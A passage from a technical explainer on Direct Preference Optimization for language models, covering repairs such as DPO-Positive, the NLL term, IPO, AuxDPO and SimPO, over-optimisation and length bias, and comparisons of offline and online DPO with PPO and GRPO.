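Arka Pal and colleagues proposed a direct repair in 2024, called DPO-Positive. It subtracts a penalty from the margin whenever the chosen answer becomes less probable than it was under the reference model:

$$\beta\left[\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)} - \lambda \max\left(0,\; \log \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

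The penalty is zero for the healthy update in the first table. In the other update, B has lost 3 units of log-probability. With $\lambda = 5$, the penalty changes the bracket from 5 to −10, the margin from 0.5 to −1, and the loss from 0.474 to 1.313. Training can no longer easily lower the loss by making both answers less likely.

A more common repair adds an imitation term to the DPO loss, usually called the NLL term, for negative log-likelihood:

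$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} - \alpha\, \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{|y_w|} \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)\right]$$

Here $|y_w|$ is the number of tokens in the chosen answer. SLiC-HF already had a similar term. It raises the chosen answer's log-probability at every step, whatever the margin.

Leng, Si and colleagues (2026), in *GroupDPO*, measured its effect. Their main subject is losses that compare several answers at once, but they also tested ordinary pairs. With a 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model, they trained on a fixed dataset and averaged the scores on 13 benchmarks:

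| Gemma 3 4B, end of training | Without NLL term | With NLL term |
|---|---|---|
| DPO on single pairs | 24.1 | 31.3 |
| Variant comparing group averages | 8.6 | 29.7 |

The model scored 27.9 before this training, so DPO without the term made it worse. In all four group losses that Leng and colleagues tracked, the implicit reward of the chosen answers fell sharply without the term, and adding the term largely prevented this. The term helped less when Qwen3-4B trained on its own newly generated solutions to mathematics problems, raising the average for single-pair DPO from 43.5 to 45.7.

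The Gemma comparison probably exaggerates what a well-tuned project would gain from the NLL term, because the runs without it used only the lowest of the four beta values that Leng and colleagues tried, which restrains the policy least. Imitation alone also can't replace comparing good answers with bad ones. A 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model went from 39.0 to 42.7 when it only imitated good answers, and to 48.5 with DPO and the NLL term together.

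Choosing better pairs can do more than either repair. In the refusal experiment, adding an imitation term prevented the drop, but Razin and colleagues raised refusal rates further by using the unchanged DPO loss on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted similarity scores. Most of those pairs contrasted a refusal with a non-refusal. Keeping up to 15% of pairs worked about as well, but refusal rates fell again beyond that.

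### One-sided labels

A problem separate from displacement is how far the policy moves from the reference model. Beta is supposed to control this distance, but Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) showed in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* that it no longer does when one answer always wins.

In the Bradley-Terry model, a win probability of 1 requires an infinite difference in reward. The closed form for the best policy then gives the losing answer a probability of zero for every positive beta. Real labellers disagree, but their disagreement may not appear in a small dataset. If 80% of people prefer summary B to summary A and three people judge the pair, there is a 51% chance that all three pick B. The preference then looks unanimous, as it always does when a pair has only one label.

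In theory, RLHF has the same optimum as DPO. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues argue that the reward model protects RLHF in practice, because developers regularise the model, which keeps its scores from reaching the infinite values that would fit the data perfectly. DPO has no separate reward model, so it loses this protection.

Their remedy begins with a more general objective, which replaces the reward with an increasing function $\Psi$ of the probability $p$ that one answer beats another, and keeps the KL penalty. When the Bradley-Terry model holds, RLHF and DPO correspond to the log-odds, $\Psi(p) = \log \frac{p}{1-p}$. Raising $p$ from 0.5 to 0.6 then increases $\Psi$ by 0.41, while raising it from 0.99 to 0.999 increases $\Psi$ by 2.31. Because this $\Psi$ has no upper limit, near-certain wins can outweigh any penalty.

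Identity preference optimization (IPO) uses $\Psi(p) = p$, which cannot exceed 1. With beta for the penalty weight, its loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{IPO}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)} - \frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2\right]$$

DPO always rewards a larger gap between the log-ratios, while IPO sets a target gap of $1/(2\beta)$. This is the target because each pair enters the derivation in both orders, once with a target of $1/\beta$ and once with a target of 0, and the squared loss is smallest halfway between them. With $\beta = 0.1$ the target is 5, which is also the gap after the healthy update to the two summaries. IPO would stop there, but DPO would keep widening the gap with 38% of its maximum weight.

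If a prompt has two equally probable answers and one wins every comparison, DPO moves the winner's probability towards 1 for any beta. IPO's optimum for that probability is $\sigma(1/(2\beta))$, which is 0.99 when beta is 0.1, 0.62 when it is 1, and 0.51 when it is 10.

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues tested IPO only on problems with three or four possible answers and no prompts. With a strong penalty, IPO stayed near the reference policy but DPO did not. IPO did worse than DPO when Meng, Xia and Chen (2024) compared losses on language models in *SimPO*. They used AlpacaEval 2, in which GPT-4 Turbo compares a model's answers to 805 prompts with its own answers, and the win rate is corrected for length. On a Mistral 7B model trained on openly available data, DPO's win rate was 15.1% and IPO's was 11.8%. On the instruction-tuned Mistral, DPO's was 26.8% and IPO's was 20.3%.

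IPO also does not prevent displacement. Its loss is zero for both updates to the summaries, including the one that makes the chosen answer rarer, and Razin and colleagues found displacement with IPO too. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) shows that a policy can reach zero IPO loss and still rank a pair wrongly, because the target is relative to the reference model. If the reference model favours the rejected answer by 8 units of log-probability and the target gap is 5, the fully trained policy still favours it by 3.

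### A network that cannot represent the best policy

Theorem 1 of the DPO paper assumes that the policy can represent any distribution over responses. Gopalan and colleagues worked out what DPO finds when the policy cannot.

They assume ideal conditions, with unlimited labels from a true reward $r^*$ through the Bradley-Terry model and an optimiser that finds the exact minimum of the loss. DPO then selects, from all the implicit rewards the network can express, the one that minimises

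$$\sum_{x,\, y,\, y'} n_{x,y,y'}\; d_{\mathrm{KL}}\Big(p_{r^*}(y \succ y' \mid x) \;\Big\|\; p_{r}(y \succ y' \mid x)\Big)$$

where $n_{x,y,y'}$ is the number of times the dataset compares $y$ with $y'$, and $d_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures the mismatch between the true and the predicted win probabilities. In geometric terms, DPO projects the true reward onto the set of expressible rewards, with the comparison counts as weights. The counts matter only if the true reward lies outside that set, because the network then has to fit some comparisons badly and the counts determine which.

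Gopalan and colleagues give an example with three answers whose true rewards are 2, 3 and 1. The policy has a single weight $\theta$ and assigns the answers probabilities proportional to $e^\theta$, $e^{-\theta}$ and 1. It starts at $\theta = 0$, where each answer has probability one third and the expected reward is 2. Raising $\theta$ makes answer 1 more probable and answer 2, the best one, less probable. No value of $\theta$ makes answer 2 the most probable and answer 3 the least.

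Now suppose almost all the comparisons are between answers 1 and 3. The implicit reward of answer 1 minus that of answer 3 is $\beta\theta$, and the true difference is 1, so DPO sets $\theta = 1/\beta$. This fits the common comparison perfectly, at the expense of answer 2. With beta at 1, the results are:

| | $\theta$ | Answer 1 (reward 2) | Answer 2 (reward 3) | Answer 3 (reward 1) | Expected reward |
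|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 0 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 2.00 |
| DPO, mostly 1 against 3 | 1 | 0.665 | 0.090 | 0.245 | 1.85 |
| DPO, mostly 1 against 2 | −0.5 | 0.186 | 0.507 | 0.307 | 2.20 |
| RLHF with the true reward | −1.0 | 0.091 | 0.664 | 0.245 | 2.42 |

Every label in the second row is honest, and answer 1 is better than answer 3, but DPO still produces a policy worse than the starting one. More labels in the same proportions would not help, because the example already assumes unlimited labels. With an accurate reward model, RLHF can't do worse than the starting policy here, because it optimises expected reward over the policies the network can represent.

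A language model is far more flexible than a policy with one weight, but it still can't represent every possible policy. The people who assemble a dataset also rarely consider this problem when choosing how many comparisons of each pair to include.

The repair, AuxDPO, adds a trainable correction $\delta$ to the implicit reward of each answer in the training data, so $n$ pairs bring $2n$ extra numbers:

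$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{Aux}} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \sigma\big(\hat r_{w,i} - \hat r_{l,i} + \delta_{w,i} - \delta_{l,i}\big) + \lambda \left\lVert \frac{1}{2n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \big(\delta_{w,i} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_{w,i} \mid x_i) + \delta_{l,i} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_{l,i} \mid x_i)\big) \right\rVert^2$$

Unrestricted corrections could fit every label by themselves and leave the policy unchanged. The second term prevents this by penalising any correction that would change the direction in which RLHF first moves the weights, so the corrections can only account for the part of the reward that the policy could not have used.

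In the three-answer case, the weight shifts probability between answers 1 and 2, and the restriction gives both the same correction. The policy must therefore account for the true difference of 1 between them, which requires $\theta = -0.5/\beta$. The correction for answer 3 is unrestricted and accounts for the remaining differences. This solution does not depend on the proportions in the data, provided answer 2 appears in some comparisons. With $\beta = 1$, the expected reward is 2.20, compared with 2.42 for RLHF. The results differ because the two methods are guaranteed to match only for large $\beta$, where the policy stays close to its starting point.

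Gopalan and colleagues then trained Llama 3.1 8B and measured its accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a test of multiple-choice questions from many subjects. They trained it either on UltraFeedback or on pairs made from 80% of MMLU-Pro itself, with the correct option as the chosen answer:

| Method | Trained on UltraFeedback | Trained on MMLU-Pro pairs |
|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 25.4 | 25.4 |
| DPO | 27.1 | 46.6 |
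| IPO | 31.7 | 47.2 |
| DPO-Positive | 32.6 | 48.3 |
| AuxDPO | 39.3 | 52.0 |

AuxDPO also outperformed DPO in every ranking test on three models of up to 8 billion parameters. These are encouraging results from the team that designed the method, but the comparison leaves out RLHF, whose solution AuxDPO is supposed to approach. The comparison also cannot show how much of the gain comes from correcting the geometry and how much from giving the loss extra freedom to absorb bad labels.

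### Over-optimisation without a reward model

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured over-optimisation in RLHF by using one reward model in place of human judges and training another on its labels. Having no separate reward model to exploit does not necessarily make DPO immune to over-optimisation.

In a 2024 study, Rafailov and colleagues trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on Reddit summaries, using DPO, IPO and a SLiC loss, each with seven values of beta. GPT-4 then compared the models' summaries with those in the dataset. Under all three losses, the win rate rose and then fell as the policies moved further from the reference model. When the penalty for moving away from the reference model was weak, most of the 6.9-billion-parameter models peaked within the first quarter of one pass through the data, then got worse.

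A formula that Gao and colleagues had fitted to reinforcement learning also described these curves:

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b \log d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})}$$

Here $R$ is the measured quality, and $a$ and $b$ are fitted constants. Quality peaks where the derivative is zero, at $\log d = a/b - 1$. Beyond that distance, the summaries get worse. IPO stayed closer to the reference model than DPO at the same beta and was less prone to decline, as its theory predicts. The largest model showed little or no over-optimisation with IPO, whereas the smallest began to decline almost immediately with every loss function.

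Developers normally monitor the training loss and the share of pairs with a positive margin, but neither was a useful warning of the decline, because neither was clearly related to the win rate for models of a given size. The study attributes the decline to a training problem with too few constraints. The pairs determine only differences between answers in the dataset, so many policies fit them equally well, and some of these policies put probability on poor answers that nobody compared. Running DPO on newly sampled answers addresses this problem more directly than changing the loss.

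Other repairs do more to keep the policy close to the reference model. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024) replaces DPO's KL penalty with one based on the chi-squared divergence, which grows faster when an answer becomes much more probable than it was under the reference model. In a constructed example, DPO over-optimises and the new method learns exponentially faster. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) also describes methods that update the reference model during training so that the policy stays close to it, although the policy can still end up far from the original model.

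### Why DPO favours long answers

An answer's log-ratio is a sum over its tokens. If training raises each token's log-probability by 0.01, the log-ratio rises by 1 for a 100-token answer and by 5 for a 500-token answer. When the chosen answer is long, a tiny change per token is enough to widen the margin, so length strongly influences the updates. Labellers often prefer longer answers, and training amplifies that preference.

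One repair adds $\alpha(|y_w| - |y_l|)$ to the margin inside the sigmoid. A pair whose chosen answer is longer then starts with a larger margin, so training on it changes the policy less. Meng and colleagues measured modest gains from this length penalty: 17.4% against DPO's 15.1% on the first Mistral model, and 27.3% against 26.8% on the other. Rafailov and colleagues found in 2024 that the penalty did not prevent over-optimisation and might even worsen it. At low KL divergence, policies trained with it did worse than those trained with plain DPO. Training could also exaggerate features other than length.

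*Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) reports better performance with answers 10% to 40% shorter, after a change to the way the loss counts the likelihood of long answers. Length-normalised DPO, the version in the Olmo 3 recipe, is simpler and compares average changes per token:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{norm}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_w|} \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \frac{\beta}{|y_l|} \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

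Dividing the log-ratio by the answer's length loosens the connection to the RLHF objective, because DPO's derivation uses the log-ratio of the whole answer. The division changes the reward that the policy implicitly optimises.

SimPO, short for simple preference optimization, also divides by length but drops the reference model entirely:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SimPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_w|} \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \frac{\beta}{|y_l|} \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x) - \gamma\right)\right]$$

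The constant $\gamma$ is the amount by which the chosen answer's average log-probability, multiplied by $\beta$, must exceed the rejected answer's before the loss falls below 0.693. Suppose that at the start of training the average log-probabilities are −1.40 for the chosen summary B and −1.88 for the rejected summary A. With $\beta = 2$ and $\gamma = 1$, the expression inside the sigmoid is $2(-1.40 + 1.88) - 1 = -0.04$, and the loss is 0.713. In SimPO, unlike DPO, a pair that the model already ranks correctly by a wide margin starts with a low loss and gets little further training.

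Meng and colleagues designed SimPO this way because a deployed model generates text from its own probabilities, without a reference model. After DPO training, the model gave the chosen answer a higher average log-probability than the rejected one in only about half of their training pairs. SimPO trains for that ordering directly. On AlpacaEval, the first Mistral model won 21.5% of its comparisons with SimPO and 15.1% with DPO, and the other won 32.1% with SimPO and 26.8% with DPO. On MT-Bench, a smaller test that GPT-4 grades from 1 to 10, the two methods scored almost the same.

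Without a reference model, nothing in the loss limits how far the policy drifts. Meng and colleagues observed little drift in practice, which they attribute to a low learning rate and varied training data. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) warns that SimPO can be less stable than DPO in aggressive training. It estimates that dropping the reference model saves 70 to 140 gigabytes of memory for a model with 70 billion parameters, but a developer with a fixed dataset can save the same memory in ordinary DPO by caching the reference log-probabilities. Liu and colleagues cite a comparison in which DPO consistently beat two reference-free variants and improved further with a strong reference model.

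### The repairs in current use

Of these repairs, length normalisation and the NLL term have the best-documented use. The Tulu 3 and Olmo 3 recipes both normalise by length. Leng and colleagues used both repairs by default in 2026 and described the NLL term as common, citing Meta's Llama 3 among other work. IPO is less widely used. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) bases one of its training methods on the IPO loss because the method optimises bounded preferences.

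The NLL term can keep a training run from failing, as the 7-point gap on Gemma shows. Once training is stable, a new loss usually adds less than preference training itself. DPO raised Llama-3-8B-Instruct's AlpacaEval win rate by 14.3 points, from 26.0% to 40.3%. Using SimPO instead raised it to 44.7%, only 4.4 points higher than DPO.

In a more extreme comparison, on MMLU-Pro, Gopalan and colleagues improved DPO by 19.5 points by replacing UltraFeedback with training pairs from the test's own subject matter. Switching from DPO to AuxDPO added 12.2 points when training on UltraFeedback but only 5.4 when training on the better-matched pairs. Few developers have training pairs so close to their final test, so 19.5 points is a generous estimate of the gain from better data.

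Selecting pairs from the same pool of answers has a smaller and less reliable effect. Leng and colleagues compared pairing a random high-scoring answer with a random low-scoring one to pairing the best answer with the worst. The best-worst pairs raised the average by about 2 points on the 7- and 32-billion-parameter Olmo models but lowered it by 1.1 points on Gemma.

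## DPO compared with reinforcement learning, and the value of fresh answers

The repairs described so far change DPO's loss or select among existing pairs, but the answers in the dataset stay the same throughout training. In RLHF, the policy keeps generating fresh answers. DPO still performed better than RLHF in the first experiments. Later comparisons mostly favoured training on fresh answers, and DPO itself improves a great deal when it trains on them.

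### The experiments of 2023

Rafailov and colleagues began with the film-review task, where a sentiment classifier supplied the true reward, so they could measure how much reward each method gained for a given KL divergence from the reference model. They did 22 training runs with different methods and settings, and tested each policy every 100 steps. DPO reached the highest reward at every level of KL divergence. It beat a version of PPO that trained on the classifier's actual scores, although DPO was given only which of two continuations had scored higher. Both methods pursue the same objective, so the result suggests that DPO optimised it better.

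GPT-4 compared human-written summaries of Reddit posts with summaries from GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, trained with either DPO or PPO. DPO won about 61% of these comparisons and PPO 57%. Both did best at or near a sampling temperature of 0, where the model always picks the most probable token. At high temperatures, PPO's win rate could fall to that of the original GPT-J, while DPO's fell much less. In a direct comparison, human judges preferred DPO's summaries to PPO's 58% of the time.

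The same two policies then summarised news articles, which neither had seen in preference training. DPO's summaries beat the reference summaries in 36% of cases, and PPO's did so in 26%. Rafailov and colleagues had reason to expect the opposite, because PPO had also trained on extra unlabelled Reddit posts.

The evidence behind these figures was limited. No model had more than 6 billion parameters, and GPT-4's verdict depended on the wording of its instructions. GPT-4 chose DPO over PPO 47% of the time when told to judge only which summary covered the important information better, and 54% when the prompt also mentioned conciseness. The second prompt gave win rates closer to those from human judges, so the researchers used it for their main results. On a dialogue task, the public PPO model they tried did no better than its base model, so they instead compared DPO with the best of 128 sampled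 answers and found that DPO did about as well or better.

### Comparisons that favoured PPO

PPO has many settings, and a poor choice can ruin it. Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, measured this on programming problems from a dataset called APPS. They trained a 34-billion-parameter Code Llama model with a reward for programs that passed every test, and added three changes to PPO one after another:

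| Training | Introductory problems solved within five attempts |
|---|---|
| SFT only | 38.6% |
| PPO with batches of 64 | 18.0% |
| + normalised advantages | 38.1% |
| + larger batches | 42.3% |
| + slowly updated reference model | 44.4% |

The basic version made the model much worse, while the last version made it clearly better. The 26-point difference between them is much larger than the gaps between DPO and PPO in the 2023 experiments, so a weak PPO baseline could easily have produced those gaps.

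Tuned in this way, PPO beat DPO on every task Xu and colleagues tested. On dialogue, GPT-4 preferred PPO's answers in 42% of comparisons and DPO's in 30%, with the rest tied. On CodeContests, a harder set of programming problems, the SFT model solved 15.2% of the test problems. PPO raised this to 22.4%, but DPO lowered it to zero. After one pass through the data, the DPO model was writing meaningless fragments of code. Its training pairs were correct and incorrect programs supplied with the dataset, none written by the model itself. The collapse looks like a severe case of likelihood displacement, though Xu and colleagues did not test for that.

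Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, found a much smaller gap. They started from Tulu 2, a 13-billion-parameter chat model, and used five preference datasets. For each one, DPO trained on the pairs directly, while PPO used a reward model trained on exactly the same pairs. Across 11 benchmarks, PPO's average lead was 0.7 points:

| Skill | PPO's score minus DPO's |
|---|---|
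| Coding | +2.9 |
| Safety | +2.3 |
| Reasoning | +1.3 |
| Instruction following | +0.1 |
| Factuality | −0.1 |
| Truthfulness | −2.5 |

PPO's lead in safety comes almost entirely from one dataset, a collection of votes by visitors to the Chatbot Arena website. On that dataset, DPO scored 67.3 for safety and PPO scored 79.4. On the other four, DPO was slightly ahead on average. The PPO models wrote out intermediate steps far more often on mathematics problems, which may explain their lead in reasoning.

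Better data improved scores more than a better algorithm did. Ivison and colleagues also ran DPO alone on 14 datasets, and the average score ranged from 51.5 to 61.0 depending on the dataset. A developer with a poor dataset would therefore gain more from replacing it than from switching to PPO.

Neither comparison isolates the effect of fresh answers, because PPO and DPO differ in their losses as well as their data. *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) removed the difference in losses by training both an offline and an online policy with the IPO loss. The offline policy trained on stored pairs. The online policy trained on its own new answers, labelled by a preference model that had been trained on the same stored pairs. A much larger preference model evaluated both policies in place of human judges. On all four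 tasks, the online policy performed better at the same KL divergence and reached a higher peak. The difference was larger for summarisation and helpfulness than for harmlessness and Chatbot Arena conversations.

### What a fixed dataset leaves open

Suppose a prompt has three possible answers and the dataset contains one pair, in which A beats B. With beta at 0.1, two very different policies have the same DPO loss:

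| | A (chosen) | B (rejected) | C (not in the data) | DPO loss | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.490 | 0.490 | 0.020 | 0.693 | 0 |
| First policy | 0.979 | 0.001 | 0.020 | 0.406 | 0.67 |
| Second policy | 0.100 | 0.0001 | 0.900 | 0.406 | 3.27 |

Both policies make A a thousand times as probable as B, which is all the loss measures. But the second policy gives answer C nine times out of ten, and nobody has checked whether C is any good. In reinforcement learning, this policy would keep writing C during training. The reward model would score it, perhaps wrongly, and the KL penalty would count the move towards C in any case. Offline DPO never generates C, so neither safeguard applies. (Xu and colleagues use a starker version, in which the reference model never gives the third answer and the DPO policy still gives it 90% of the time.)

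Researchers describe this problem in terms of coverage, meaning how well the data represents the answers that a policy might give. Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, assume that the answers in the dataset come from the reference model, and define coverage by a bound on how much more probable a policy can make any answer:

$$\max_{x,\,y} \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} \le C$$

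Global coverage requires this bound to hold for every policy, including one that always gives the same very unlikely answer. If the reference model gives a 100-token answer an average probability of 0.1 per token, $C$ must be at least $10^{100}$. Local coverage requires the bound only for policies within a certain KL divergence of the reference model, which usually allows a far smaller $C$.

Song and colleagues proved that DPO needs global coverage to guarantee a good policy, while RLHF needs only local coverage. RLHF uses the policy's own samples to estimate its KL divergence from the reference model, so it can keep the policy inside the region that the data covers. DPO lacks this control, so with incomplete coverage the divergence can be infinite, even though DPO is derived from an objective that penalizes it.

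These are worst-case results. A neural network shares its weights across all answers, so training on A and B also changes C, often for the better. Song and colleagues show that this sharing can let DPO find a good answer that is missing from the dataset. They also propose hybrid preference optimization, a partial fix that applies the DPO loss to stored pairs and adds a KL penalty estimated from fresh, unlabelled answers. It outperformed DPO on summarizing Reddit posts and on general chat benchmarks.

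### Iterative and online DPO

The more direct remedy is to have the policy write the pairs. *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback*, by Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2024), gives a simple procedure:

1. **Sample.** The current policy writes two answers to a prompt.
2. **Label.** An AI judge picks the better answer. Guo and colleagues used PaLM 2-L, a large Google model, to judge the answers of a much smaller PaLM 2 model. It scored each pair in both orders, and they averaged the results, because such judges can favour an answer for its position.
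3. **Update.** The DPO loss changes the policy's weights, with the two answers treated as fixed text.
4. **Repeat.** The updated policy writes the next pair.

Offline DPO carries out the first two steps once, before training. Iterative DPO repeats them in rounds, typically after each pass through the prompts. Online DPO repeats them at every update.

Some versions also reset the reference model to a recent copy of the policy. Beta then limits only how far the policy moves from the latest copy, so the policy can keep learning after it has moved far from the original model. Guo and colleagues kept the original SFT model as the reference throughout.

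Human raters strongly preferred online DPO to offline DPO in their experiments:

| Task | Online DPO better | Tie | Offline DPO better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries | 63.7% | 28.6% | 7.7% |
| Helpfulness | 58.6% | 21.2% | 20.2% |
| Harmlessness | 60.3% | 35.9% | 3.8% |

Switching IPO and SLiC from offline to online training gave similar results. In a four-way comparison of summaries, raters chose online DPO 58% of the time, while offline DPO, RLHF and reinforcement learning from AI feedback were each chosen 7% of the time or less. Offline DPO deteriorated sharply after about 3,500 training steps, but online DPO kept improving.

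Part of these margins is due to the judge. The offline policy trained on stored human labels and the online policy on labels from PaLM 2-L, so the two differed in the source of their labels as well as the age of the answers. The judge also makes the method easy to steer. When Guo and colleagues prompted it to prefer shorter answers, the average length fell from about 120 tokens to 40, and the answers were still better than the SFT model's. *Direct Advantage Regression* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) uses scores from the AI judge instead of choices between two answers, and reports better results than online AI feedback.

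Xu and colleagues' safety experiment comes closer to changing only the data. After ordinary DPO on a public safety dataset, a Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters had a safety rate of only 55.4%. The model had learned to answer from a different dataset, so the safety pairs were unlike its own answers. Extra fine-tuning on the safety dataset's safe answers raised the rate to 71.8%. Xu and colleagues then had this fine-tuned model write new answers, labelled them with a reward model and ran DPO again. The rate rose to 86.7% after the first round and 99.7% after the second, about the same as PPO's 99.5%. PPO's answers were still far more helpful, however, so fresh pairs did not remove the whole difference between the two methods.

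Online DPO gives up some of the simplicity that made DPO attractive, though it still needs no critic. During training, the policy has to generate text, something has to label it, and the reference model has to score every new pair.

### How fresh the answers need to be

Semi-online DPO lies between offline and online DPO. A separate copy of the policy generates the answers, and this copy is updated only once every set number of training steps. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) varied that interval and compared the results with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the reinforcement learning method behind DeepSeek's reasoning model R1.

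GRPO replaces PPO's critic with a comparison among several answers to the same prompt. In the version that Lanchantin and colleagues used, the advantage of answer $y_i$ is its reward minus the average reward of its group of $N$ answers:

$$A(y_i) = r(y_i) - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} r(y_j)$$

Suppose two of eight solutions to a mathematics problem are correct, and each correct solution earns a reward of 1 and each incorrect one 0. The average reward is 0.25, so the correct solutions have an advantage of 0.75 and the others −0.25.

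All the runs started from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. For mathematics, a program checked the final answers, and each DPO pair contained a random correct solution and a random incorrect one. For ordinary user requests, a reward model scored the answers, and each pair contained the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring ones. Even the offline runs used answers from the starting model, so their data was fresh at the first step and became outdated as the policy changed.

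| Method | Generator updated | Math500 | AlpacaEval 2 (GPT-4o as judge) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | | 47.4 | 32.0 |
| Offline DPO | never | 53.7 | 39.4 |
| Semi-online DPO | every 100 steps | 58.9 | |
| Semi-online DPO | every 10 steps | 57.2 | 61.1 |
| Semi-online DPO | every 5 steps | | 58.5 |
| Online DPO | every step | 58.7 | 62.8 |
| GRPO | every step | 58.1 | 59.1 |

Moving from offline to online DPO added 5 points on mathematics and 23 on user requests. The differences among the other trained models are small, and on mathematics they are within the margin of error. An interval of 100 steps worked for mathematics but made training unstable on user requests, where the policy went through all 1,000 prompts every 32 steps. A longer interval lets many machines generate answers in parallel without waiting for each update.

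Fresh answers also removed the need for the NLL term, one of the fixes used in offline DPO. Lanchantin and colleagues added it to online and semi-online DPO on mathematics and saw no benefit, since the chosen answers were not losing much probability without it.

On mathematics, models trained by online DPO with a fixed reference model sometimes wrote shorter and shorter answers and lost accuracy. Updating the reference model reduced that risk. The next-token distribution also narrowed sharply under both DPO and GRPO, which leaves less variety for later training. On user requests, answers grew longer because the reward model gave longer answers higher scores. The researchers therefore used a length-adjusted reward to choose which version of each model to keep, but part of the 23-point gain may still come from features that both the reward model and GPT-4o happen to score highly.

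These results are hard to reconcile with those of Xu and colleagues, whose iterative DPO solved 34.2% of introductory APPS problems, less than the SFT model and ten points below PPO. One possible reason is how each group handled the hardest problems. When all five of the policy's programs failed, Xu and colleagues used a solution from the dataset as the chosen answer, which brought back text unlike the policy's own. Lanchantin and colleagues skipped such problems. Nobody has tested whether this explains the difference, and Lanchantin and colleagues' experiments cover only one starting model.

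### Why fresh answers help

Tang and colleagues tested whether online training does better because the policy trains on a far wider range of answers. They saved every pair from an online run and used them as an offline dataset. Training on the pairs in their original order reproduces the online run exactly, but shuffling them removed most of the advantage. A little shuffling didn't reduce performance, which fits the success of semi-online DPO. So on most tasks, a broad collection of answers couldn't replace answers close to what the policy would currently write. However, on the Chatbot Arena data the shuffled pairs came close to the online result, and for larger models the gap narrowed on two of three tasks.

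Better answers did not solve the problem either. Tang and colleagues built another offline dataset from pairs of answers that were both written by the final online policy, which was strong. A policy trained on these pairs, starting from the SFT model, barely improved. Pairs with at least one answer from the SFT model worked better.

Learning to rank answers also proved different from learning to write them. After offline training, the policy's implicit rewards ranked 60% to 70% of the stored pairs correctly. The online policies ranked fewer than half correctly but wrote better answers. For the offline runs, ranking accuracy was almost unrelated to the quality of the text.

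*Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (2025) attributes the gap to the KL penalty, which restrains the policy poorly in offline methods because they apply it only through answers that the policy did not write. The theory of Song and colleagues supports this explanation, but the KL penalty cannot explain the whole gap. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) point out in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* that adding an explicit KL penalty to DPO does not completely close the gap, and that SimPO does well without a reference model.

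Swamy and colleagues ask why online training with a learned reward model can beat direct training on the same human comparisons, when in theory it should have no advantage. The reward model's labels on new answers contain no information about human preferences beyond what was in the comparisons it learned from, and sampling from the policy adds none either. They prove that RLHF and direct training lead to the same policy if optimisation is perfect and the reward model and the policy can express the same rewards.

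One study compared offline and online training of Pythia models on Reddit summaries, using the DPO loss for both. In the online arm, the policy wrote 25 summaries per post, and a reward model trained on the original pairs picked the best and worst as a new pair. This raised the win rate by 10 to 12 points over offline DPO, regardless of how much of the original dataset was used. Nearly tripling the number of prompts for online training barely helped, so the number of new pairs did not explain the gain.

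Their explanation is that judging a summary is easier than writing one. A reward model gives the finished text a single score. DPO must express the same judgement through the probability of every token, and each of those probabilities depends on how the rest of the summary might go. The reward model can therefore learn a simple rule from relatively few pairs. Reinforcement learning then searches only among policies that do well under simple rules, whereas offline DPO searches among all policies that fit the pairs, including many that would not do well under any simple rule.

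Some of their measurements support this. Reward models predicted held-out preferences more accurately than policies trained on the same pairs. A reward model much smaller than the policy also picked the best of several summaries about as well as one the same size as the policy, which suggests that judging summaries takes less capacity than writing them.

If this explanation is right, online training should lose its advantage on tasks where judging is as hard as writing. Swamy and colleagues tried two such tasks. In one, the model wrote two-word summaries, and an extra round of online DPO raised the win rate by about 1 point at most. In the other, summaries were scored by ROUGE-L, which measures how many words of a human-written reference summary appear in the model's summary in the same order. To judge by that standard, a reward model would have to know the reference summary, and a model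 that knew it could write it out. Online DPO didn't improve results on this task, although another pass of offline DPO still helped a little.

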